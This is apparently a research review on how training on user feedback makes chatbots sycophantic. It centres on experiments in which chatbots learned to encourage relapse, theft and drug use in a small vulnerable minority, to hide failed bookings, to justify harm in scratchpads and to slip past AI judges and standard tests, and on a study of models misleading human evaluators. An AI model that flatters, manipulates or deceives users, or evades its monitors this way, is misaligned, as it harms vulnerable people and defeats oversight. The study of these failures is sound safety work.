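The participants in Cheng's study were American adults with an average age of 38, and they were not chosen for being vulnerable. Their preference for the sycophantic adviser did not depend significantly on any trait the researchers tested, including demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. If most kinds of people share this preference, changing the mix of people who give feedback can't cancel it out.

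Choosing raters well can still help. Suppose a chatbot's most active raters prefer agreement in 65% of comparisons, while users as a whole would prefer it in 55%. If the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training and β is 0.2, training on the active raters raises that rate to 85%. Weighting the ratings to match the population reduces it to 41%, which is still twice the rate before training. Collecting more ratings from a representative sample would only measure the 55% more precisely.

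*From Preference Data to Personalization* is more optimistic and suggests that representative pools of raters may better capture people's objections to undeserved validation. It cites the Community Alignment dataset, in which raters from five countries slightly preferred replies that did not validate invalid moral claims. But those raters may have approached the task differently from visitors to Chatbot Arena, asking which reply reflected good values instead of which one they liked. The difference between the datasets could come from how people judged the replies, who they were or which conversations they saw.

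Who rates the replies probably matters as well. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour replies that agree with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, user feedback has a disadvantage that annotation by other people can avoid, and choosing different users would not remove it.

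*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two replies can't show whether the rater found one truer or only more agreeable. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it seems too strong. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model favour truthful replies more often just by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring. The model had evidently learned something about truth from its training data, which included both human and AI judgements, but truth carried too little weight in its scores.

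Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In this report's notation, that penalty is β × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the first example, it would be 0.20, equal to the lead the raters had given the agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar one reduced sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it, which users' approval can't provide.

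### When agreement is what the user needs

Agreeing with people is often correct. A chatbot should tell a user who has solved an equation correctly that she is right, and someone whose father has just died doesn't need it to question whether his grief is proportionate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A developer who penalised all agreement would also penalise many good replies.

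OpenAI made its next default model, GPT-5, less validating in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". The complaints may reflect a real loss of support, a dependence on flattery or both, and usage figures can't show which.

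A chatbot can in principle be kind without endorsing everything. In Cheng's first experiment, some replies disapproved of the user's behaviour in a warm, informal style. The verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the style made no significant difference. A chatbot could tell someone that it understands why she lost her temper and still suggest that she apologise.

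*From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Its own experiment used no human ratings. The researchers chose values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a language model turn them into grading rules. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress it. The effect is modest, but it means that replacing users with an AI judge doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

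### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so their percentages describe an older generation. Results for later models suggest an improvement. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-collecting site, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for standard GPT-5 and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists changes for standard GPT-5 of −0.69 among free users and −0.75 among paying users, which appear to mean that sycophancy fell by 69% and 75%. If so, OpenAI was by then measuring sycophancy in real use as well as in prepared tests, which it had not done before releasing HH.

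Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, a reminder that a chatbot can also err in the opposite direction. These are developers' assessments of their own models, and scores from different companies' tests aren't comparable.

Tests can also miss sycophancy that appears only when a model knows something about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, both a matching user profile and a conversation that revealed a different person's character and views increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. A model that does well on isolated questions may therefore still flatter someone who has confided in it during a long conversation.

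## How a model learns to exploit a vulnerable minority

A chatbot that flatters everybody is fairly easy to catch, and OpenAI noticed its own within days. A chatbot would be much harder to catch if it gave sound advice to 98 users out of 100 and encouraged the other two to drink, steal or gamble. Williams and colleagues produced one like this by training on feedback from simulated users.

### The training loop

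The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 conversation openings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, played the chatbot. Another copy of it played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini played the user instead because Llama wasn't realistic enough.

In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of new conversations. The team labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of them thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method for single replies marked good or bad. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, because a company would be most likely to release it.

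The researchers decided what the simulated users liked. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and non-gameable users wanted it to advise against it. The experiment therefore tests what training does if some people reward harmful advice, but it can't show how many real people do.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

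In the first experiments, every user was gameable.

| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | Approval of the habit | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, ask for more details or talk the user out of booking |
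| Risky actions | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a politically charged question | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and gave some bad advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO produces new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the model's safety training discouraged the replies that users rated highest.

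In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, described it as borrowing, and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing.

The chatbots also misbehaved on topics that were not in their training data, and sometimes in other settings. A model trained only on risky actions later lied about bookings. Harmful behaviour also increased substantially in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not specific to Llama. All of these models are small compared with those behind leading commercial chatbots.

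### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to relapse. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of gameable and other users. Each conversation began with notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits, written as if from the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The traits of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested that they made their own decisions.

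With only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful habits, and it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. According to Williams and colleagues, the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how often the chatbot harmed them. The training method suggests how this happens:

1. The starting model discourages the habit in nearly all its replies, but random variation makes some replies softer than others.
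2. Gameable users rate the softer replies higher, and the other users rate them lower. Soft replies therefore tend to earn a thumbs-up when the notes describe a dependent user and a thumbs-down when they describe an independent one.
3. The notes are part of the context, so the model becomes more lenient with people who look dependent and stays firm with the rest.
4. The next round starts from this more lenient behaviour. Some replies now approve of the habit outright, and dependent users give these the highest ratings of all.

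The researchers demonstrated the effect with a message from a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. They gave the same message to a model trained with 10% gameable users and changed only the character traits in the notes about him. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him that he needed a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model praised him for staying off the drug for three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

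A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Computer scientists usually study backdoors that attackers plant, but in this experiment ordinary training on ratings created one.

Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable conversations may matter more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If a service had a million rated conversations about personal problems and 2% came from gameable users, that would be 20,000 conversations. At 0.1%, it would be 1,000. If the argument is right, a model trained on a larger service's conversations could learn to target a smaller minority.

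### Removing the word "gullible"

Notes that describe someone as gullible may make it too easy for the chatbot to identify vulnerable users. The researchers also tested four other ways of distinguishing users, which they describe in an appendix.

| What set gameable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but fairly clear wording in the first message | Chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
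| No notes, and only faint differences in wording | Chatbot struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Identical first messages, so only later messages could differ | 75% of conversations harmful with gameable users, 20% with the others |
| Notes that mentioned a liking for red instead of blue | Chatbot learned faster than with the original notes |

The word "gullible" may even have slowed the training. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model responds more cautiously to someone whose notes contain that description, so it produces fewer harmful replies. The result for colours shows that the cue can be any trait that correlates with the ratings, even one unrelated to vulnerability.

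However, half of the users in these four experiments were gameable, and faint cues are much less useful when gameable users are rare. Suppose a model gains as much reward from endorsing a harmful habit with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. Endorsing the habit then raises its expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, the slightest hint is enough. If 2% are, the odds before any hint are 1 to 49, so the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

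The original notes easily met that standard because the researchers wrote different traits for the two groups, but the identical first messages would not have met it. If the chatbot had still encouraged 75% of gameable users and 20% of everyone else in a population of 1,000 with 20 gameable users, it would have encouraged 15 gameable users and 196 others. Most of those 211 people would have given it low ratings, so further training would have made it more cautious. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users.

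The 2% result therefore depends on the chatbot having good information about each user. Real products may well have such information. If four independent hints are each three times as common among gameable users as among others, the combination of all four is 81 times as common. A long conversation could easily contain four, and a memory feature can collect them over months. The researchers used the notes partly to stand in for what a chatbot might learn about a user in a very long conversation, but they did not test whether it would learn to target 2% of users with such conversations in place of the notes.

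### How the chatbot justified its advice

The team also asked the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The chatbots had never used a scratchpad during training, so training had not rewarded any particular reasoning. Even so, they nearly always reasoned in support of the harmful advice, usually by claiming that it was good for the user.

According to the notes in an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, he had always opposed taking it, and he was overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one scratchpad, it concluded that the doctors were wrong. In another, it misread the notes and claimed that he would die without the drug. Yet when the researchers asked the chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

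Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also had to use a very forceful prompt, which repeatedly asked the model why it wanted what it wanted, because gentler prompts produced only vague explanations. The scratchpads are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, but they do suggest that a developer couldn't rely on a model's explanations to find the problem.

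### Adding safety data

The first remedy was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. It reduced harm slightly in some settings but didn't help much, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.

One likely reason is that the two sources of data don't contradict each other. A safety dataset teaches the model to respond well to the people and requests it contains. If none of them resembles a dependent user with notes from earlier sessions, the model can learn safe behaviour from the dataset and still behave harmfully with users who reward it.

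### Removing harmful conversations

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto any conversation in which the chatbot's replies seemed harmful, so that a user's approval of those replies couldn't influence training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a long list of principles or a harm scale from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. In another version, they used vetoed replies as examples of what not to write. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably in all four settings, and the benefits of the best versions didn't add up when the researchers combined them.

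In therapy talk and politics, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour even though the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations. For example, a reply that firmly opposes drinking might score 1.2 for harm and get a rating of 3 from a gameable user, while one that says everybody slips sometimes might score 1.8 and get a 6. Both pass the judge, and training on the difference between them makes the model more lenient, to the point where it produces replies more lenient than any it trained on. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was vetoing almost every conversation, but training on the few that passed still pushed the model towards leniency.

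The judge might have been more useful after training, when it could have blocked most of the harmful replies in these two settings before they reached a user.

The bookings failed for a different reason. When the booking tool broke down, the chatbot had three main options:

| Reply | User's reaction | Judge's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the error | Tends to rate it low | Lets it through |
| Claim that the booking succeeded | Rates it high | Usually vetoes it |
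| Suggest that the user may not want to book after all | Rates it fairly high | Often lets it through |

Lying about the error worked well without the judge but no longer earned a thumbs-up with it. The judge did not make admitting the error any more rewarding, so the most rewarding reply left was to hide it and discourage the booking, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

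The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't and that hiding an error was a form of deception. It still missed many of the subtler attempts. GPT-4o-mini could measure this tactic when a separate test asked specifically whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book. A more specific veto might therefore have worked better, but the developer would have had to anticipate the tactic.

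The researchers' setup may also explain part of the nudging, because their template for the error message told the chatbot not to suggest booking after an error. The starting model received the same instruction and rarely discouraged anyone, so training must have caused the increase. But the instruction may have made this tactic easier to find.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

The team gave the trained models a public toxicity test and two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, one on quiz questions and one on feedback about a piece of work. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

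When all users were gameable, the models trained on therapy talk and politics scored slightly worse. The booking model's scores stayed about the same, and the risky-actions model became less sycophantic on the tests while its advice got worse. With 2% of users gameable, the therapy model's scores were indistinguishable from its scores before training.

Quiz questions and unfinished sentences contain no sign of a dependent user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. A model that targets its victims more precisely therefore does better on a general test. Safety data made this problem worse, because it improved the therapy model's test scores without making the model much safer for gameable users.

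A developer would be more likely to find the problem by examining real conversations. Among 200 therapy conversations chosen at random, about four would be with gameable users, and an AI judge would probably recognise the harm in most of them. But if only one in 50 of a general chatbot's conversations resembled therapy, one in 2,500 of all its conversations would be with a gameable user. An outside tester couldn't do this check without access to the conversations.

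Another option is to add the cue to the test. In comments on their online summary of the paper, Williams and colleagues guessed that the standard tests would show far more sycophancy and toxicity if every prompt included a gameable user's character traits. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests periodically with each user's stored memory, although this would probably miss some kinds of harm.

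### From simulated users to real products

The researchers acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it and reward the chatbot. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would.

The feedback was also unusually plentiful, with one conversation in eight receiving a label, compared with about one heart per thousand messages at Meta. Because the labels depended on rank, the highest-rated conversations counted as a thumbs-up even in the first round, when the chatbot had not yet written anything a gameable user would really have liked. A real user might not have clicked at all. The same small preference could still show up in a very large number of real clicks, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would take.

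Williams and colleagues tested safety examples and vetoes but not a separate safety reward, like the one Meta combined with hearts. Such a reward could stop the training from favouring encouragement to relapse if it carried enough weight and the safety model detected the harm. The booking experiment gives some reason to doubt that the safety model would always detect it.

A larger model could be more or less likely to exploit vulnerable users. It is better at inferring what someone is like from a few sentences, but it may also have had more thorough safety training. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. This remains a prediction, because their own training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase harm.

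The researchers mainly answer doubts about the simulated users by arguing that their conclusion requires only a small minority to give such feedback. This argument is strongest for therapy talk, where they tested a small minority, and they extend it to risky actions by analogy. It is hardly needed in the booking setting, because no customer can see that the tool has failed. Some real ratings also fit the assumption about user feedback. Claude's users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups to conversations flagged for disempowerment potential, although this doesn't show that training on the ratings would lead a model to target anyone.

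Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. One was the suicide of a man who had been talking to a chatbot from Chai. The researchers say the chatbot's messages look consistent with the behaviour in their experiments and could have resulted from Chai selecting replies for engagement. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, so such cases could be more common there however the chatbots are trained.

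Testing the theory on real users would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage addicts to relapse. The researchers call this costly and potentially unethical, and rely instead on a study with human evaluators.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model's mistakes more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

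For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| | Stories, similar judgements | Stories, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
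|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The story model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

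Williams and colleagues argued that this made their results more credible. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With user feedback, it can adapt to the person in the conversation. The researchers reasoned that if training can teach a model to mislead annotators, it should more easily teach one to mislead users.

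Micah Carroll, who led that study with Marcus Williams, later co-wrote a critique of the experiment they had cited. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious flaws in the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models' input didn't include the stories, so their scores could reflect only whether an argument sounded good. The model being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

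Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer Llama model and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In a control run that kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy was near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. This doesn't support their conclusion that the missing text was the only cause of the original reward hacking. Restoring the text explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning instruction may explain why accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

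A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that real evaluators with little time can't check long documents. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate these limits. The reply makes the setup more defensible as a study of poorly informed judges, but the original paper presented it as standard training and didn't mention that the stories were withheld.

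The programming result is more convincing. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat either experiment with human evaluators.

The critique removes much of the support that Williams and colleagues drew from the story task, but it doesn't apply to their own simulations. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say user feedback has already had this effect in a commercial product.

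## What excluding high-risk users changes

Excluding high-risk users from training might prevent a chatbot from learning, through their ratings, how to exploit them. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training the same chatbot with and without those users' feedback and comparing how the two versions treat them. Conclusions about exclusion are therefore inferences from simple models and from experiments that tested something else.

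### Four kinds of exclusion

Excluding a high-risk user can mean barring her from the product, giving her a different model, keeping her conversations out of the training data, or ignoring only her ratings.

| Measure | Which model answers her | Do her conversations affect training? | Do her ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring her | None | Only earlier ones | Only earlier ones |
| Giving her a separate model | A more restricted one | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
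| Leaving out her chats | The same as everyone's | No | No |
| Leaving out only her ratings | The same as everyone's | Yes, with other people judging the replies | No |

Character.AI has tried both a separate model and a ban. In December 2024, when children as young as 13 could sign up, it introduced a version of its model for users under 18. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, the company built this version to prevent romantic or suggestive conversations and stopped teenagers from editing the chatbot's replies to get around the limits. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, quotes Character.AI guidelines that describe stricter classifiers and a narrower choice of characters for teenagers. These measures determined which replies teenagers received but not whose feedback trained the model, since a developer can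 train a teen model on ratings from teenagers, adults or annotators.

The ban came less than a year later. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would first limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end it for them by 25 November. Teenagers could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users and quoted the company's explanation that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report from The Verge, said the company had introduced a system to find users who had lied about their age, based partly on which characters they chose.

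Meta took a similar step in January 2026. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a revised version was ready, but let them keep using its general assistant. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age recognition flagged as minors.

Banning users stops new feedback from them but doesn't remove feedback already collected. A year after Character.AI announced its ban, it still held chat histories from accounts registered to minors. If a company has already trained a model on such chats, the model keeps what it learned from them until the company retrains it without those chats.

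The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that ChatGPT for Teens is the regular ChatGPT with added safeguards. OpenAI has also written principles for how the chatbot should behave with users aged 13 to 17, in addition to its general ones. If the underlying model is the same for everyone, these safeguards have to counteract any unsuitable habits it has learned from adults' ratings.

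### A model with two types of user

A simple model shows when leaving out ratings should help. The chatbot chooses between a harmful reply, H, and a safe one, S, and the two types of user reward them differently:

| | Reward for H | Reward for S |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 1 | 0 |
| Other user | −1 | 1 |

Let g be the share of gameable users. If the chatbot can't tell the types apart, H scores an average of g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1, and S scores 1 − g. H scores higher than S only if more than two thirds of users are gameable. With 2% gameable, H scores −0.96 and S scores 0.98, so the other users' ratings protect everyone from H.

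If the chatbot can tell from cues which users are gameable, the other users' ratings no longer offer this protection. It can give gameable users H and everyone else S, as the chatbot in the 2% experiment did. With each gameable user, it receives 1 for H and 0 for S, whether such users make up 2% of the total or 0.002%.

Leaving out every gameable user's ratings removes the reward for H but doesn't add one for S. The chatbot's behaviour with gameable users then depends on the starting model and on how the reward model generalises from other people's ratings. The table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β at 0.2 and a starting model that gives these users H in 1% of its replies. The size of the lead in the last row is invented.

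| What determines the scores for users who look gameable | Lead of H over S | How often the trained model gives them H |
|---|---|---|
| Their own ratings, without exclusion | 1 | 60% |
| Other users' dislike of H, carried over in full | −2 | Less than once in a million replies |
| Nothing, so that H and S score the same | 0 | 1% |
| Other users' liking for warm, approving replies | 0.5 | 11% |

Excluding high-risk users improves on the 60% figure in all three cases, but the outcome ranges from almost no harm to 11 times as much as before training. The last case is plausible because many people enjoy a chatbot that encourages a shopping spree, and a reward model trained on their feedback might also give high scores to encouraging someone with a gambling addiction. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour spread to topics and sometimes whole settings that were missing from the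 training data, so a model may still learn to harm a group whose conversations were removed.

Excluding high-risk users also does little when most kinds of people reward the harmful reply, such as a false claim that a flight was booked or the sycophantic advice in Cheng's experiments.

A high-risk user's behaviour can still influence training after the developer removes her ratings. If her conversations stay in the data, a model that predicts whether users keep talking will learn from them. The developer may also count her visits in its A/B tests. If she visits more often when using a version that exploits her, those visits could lead the developer to release it.

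### When the detector misses people

No detector will find every gameable user. Take a service with 100,000 users, of whom 2% are gameable, and a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Gameable | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Excluded | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Kept | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |

Excluding high-risk users reduces the gameable share from 2% to 0.21%, but 73% of the people the developer excludes are not gameable. The 200 gameable users who remain are far too few to make H worthwhile if the chatbot can't recognise them, but they would be enough if it had perfect cues.

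For cues in between, H is worthwhile only if at least two thirds of the people who show the cue are gameable. Before exclusion, there are 49 other users for every gameable one, so the cue must be more than 98 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The threshold was 49 in the earlier example because a wrong guess there lost the model as much as a right one gained, whereas here it loses twice as much. After exclusion, the cue must be more than 931 times as common. If each of several independent hints is three times as common among gameable users, the chatbot needs five hints before exclusion and seven afterwards. The detector makes targeting harder, but a long conversation or a memory feature could still supply seven hints.

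This calculation treats the missed users as typical gameable users, but they may not be. If the detector reads the same conversations as the chatbot and uses them well, the users it misses will look ordinary, and the chatbot will also have little to distinguish them by. If the detector relies on other information, the users it misses may be easy to recognise from what they write. Suppose half of the 200 missed users describe their dependence on the chatbot in words that only one in 10,000 of the others would use. The people who write this way would then be 100 gameable users and about nine others. Since 92% of them are gameable, the chatbot can learn to give them H.

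Tests of ChatGPT's age prediction show that a detector can miss signs of a user's age that the chatbot itself recognises. In tests published in October, the American advocacy group Common Sense Media sent 982 prompts suggesting a teenage user from accounts registered to adults. Some prompts said outright that the user was 13. The Indian Express reports that ChatGPT acknowledged these ages in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teen version. The system relies partly on usage patterns over time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026), so a week of testing may have been too short to trigger it. The tests did not involve training, but if a developer used such a detector to choose training data, the missed teenagers' ratings would enter the data along with plain statements of their age.

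On a service with a million users, the same detector would leave 2,000 gameable people in the data, as many as the smaller service had before it excluded anyone. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. If so, growth in the number of users could cancel much of the benefit of excluding high-risk ones.

### Age and distress as substitutes

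The detector in the example looks for gameable users, but a company is more likely to look for minors or people in distress. Suppose that 10% of the 100,000 users are minors, roughly the share on Character.AI, and that minors are twice as likely as adults to be gameable. A perfect age filter would then remove about 360 of the 2,000 gameable users. The other 1,640 are adults and would remain, so the gameable share would fall only from 2% to 1.8%.

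Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, made a similar objection to the company's ban. She says in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that the ban does not change the incentives behind the product's design, because adults are susceptible to manipulation too. The ban may still protect teenagers, which is a good reason to have one, but it does little to change what the chatbot learns from everyone else.

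People in a crisis are harder to find because they are rare. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure cited in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. Among 100,000 users, the detector in the example would catch 135 of the 150 such people and wrongly flag about 4,990 others, so 97% of its flags would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the other users, about 43% of its flags would be mistakes.

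The 0.15% figure covers a single week, and distress comes and goes, so a developer would probably have to exclude conversations or periods of time rather than permanently mark a person as high-risk.

### What exclusion costs

Ratings from most of the 6,700 excluded users in the first example would have helped to protect the others. On average, this group gives H a reward of (1,800 − 4,900) ÷ 6,700 = −0.46 and S a reward of 4,900 ÷ 6,700 = 0.73. If the chatbot can see that someone resembles the flagged users but can't tell whether that person is gameable, training on the group's ratings teaches it to give that person the safe reply. Excluding these ratings removes some of the best evidence against giving H to people who look vulnerable.

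The chatbot could learn to distinguish gameable users from the rest of the flagged group. Because 27% of the flagged users are gameable, a further cue has to be only about 5.4 times as common among them as among the other flagged users for H to increase the expected reward. Two of the hints described above would be enough. The flagged users' ratings can therefore help if the chatbot sees only a rough sign of vulnerability, but they can do serious harm if it sees more detail.

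By the same arithmetic, if a developer trained a separate model on high-risk users' own ratings, gameable users would make up 27% of the raters instead of 2%. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to get worse in the extreme case, where each user gets a personal adaptation of the model. A separate model for teenagers or people in distress is therefore safest if someone other than its users decides which replies are good.

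Excluding high-risk users' feedback from training also discards their complaints. A teenager with an eating disorder might give a thumbs-down to a joke about her weight that most adults would find funny. If the developer ignores her rating, the remaining ratings favour the joke, and the chatbot may keep telling it to her and to people like her. The model can become tuned to resilient adults even though it serves everyone. Barring her from the chatbot would keep her from hearing the joke, but a teenager whom the detector missed would still hear it.

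Excluding high-risk users can remove a small share of all feedback but a large share of the feedback on the problems those users discuss. If 4,000 of the 100,000 users talk about depression and the detector flags 3,000 of them, the developer loses 75% of the people who could rate replies on that subject, but only 6.7% of all raters. Replies to depressed users could become less useful, as could replies to a nurse or a worried parent whom the detector had flagged for asking about depression.

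Barring people can also harm those who depend on the chatbot. Jain told Nolan that Character.AI had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley also feared some might harm themselves. Character.AI had reduced the daily limit in stages and given users lists of other teen forums and mental-health resources. Excluding people only from training avoids this risk because they can keep using the chatbot.

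### The risk of keeping risk scores

To exclude high-risk users, a company has to identify them, and it may later use its records about them for other purposes. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell its assets. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the planned sale covers chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, as well as risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged.

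A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the sale. They say the proposed contract does not require the buyer to keep the company's privacy promises or honour users' requests to delete their data. The court had not yet approved the auction, so the data may never be sold. Still, a label such as "overdependent" or "suicidal" can become valuable to someone other than the company that created it, and at the error rates above it would often be wrong.

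Checking ages also reduces users' privacy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. A developer could reduce the privacy risk by running its detector only when it assembles the training data and then deleting the scores. But the developer would then find it harder to check whether the detector worked, or to explain to a user why it had ignored her feedback.

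### Keeping only the complaints

A developer could ignore high-risk users' thumbs-ups but keep their thumbs-downs. This would keep the teenager's objection to the joke about her weight but remove a dependent user's approval of a relapse. In the two-type model, this works perfectly because gameable users reward H but never punish S.

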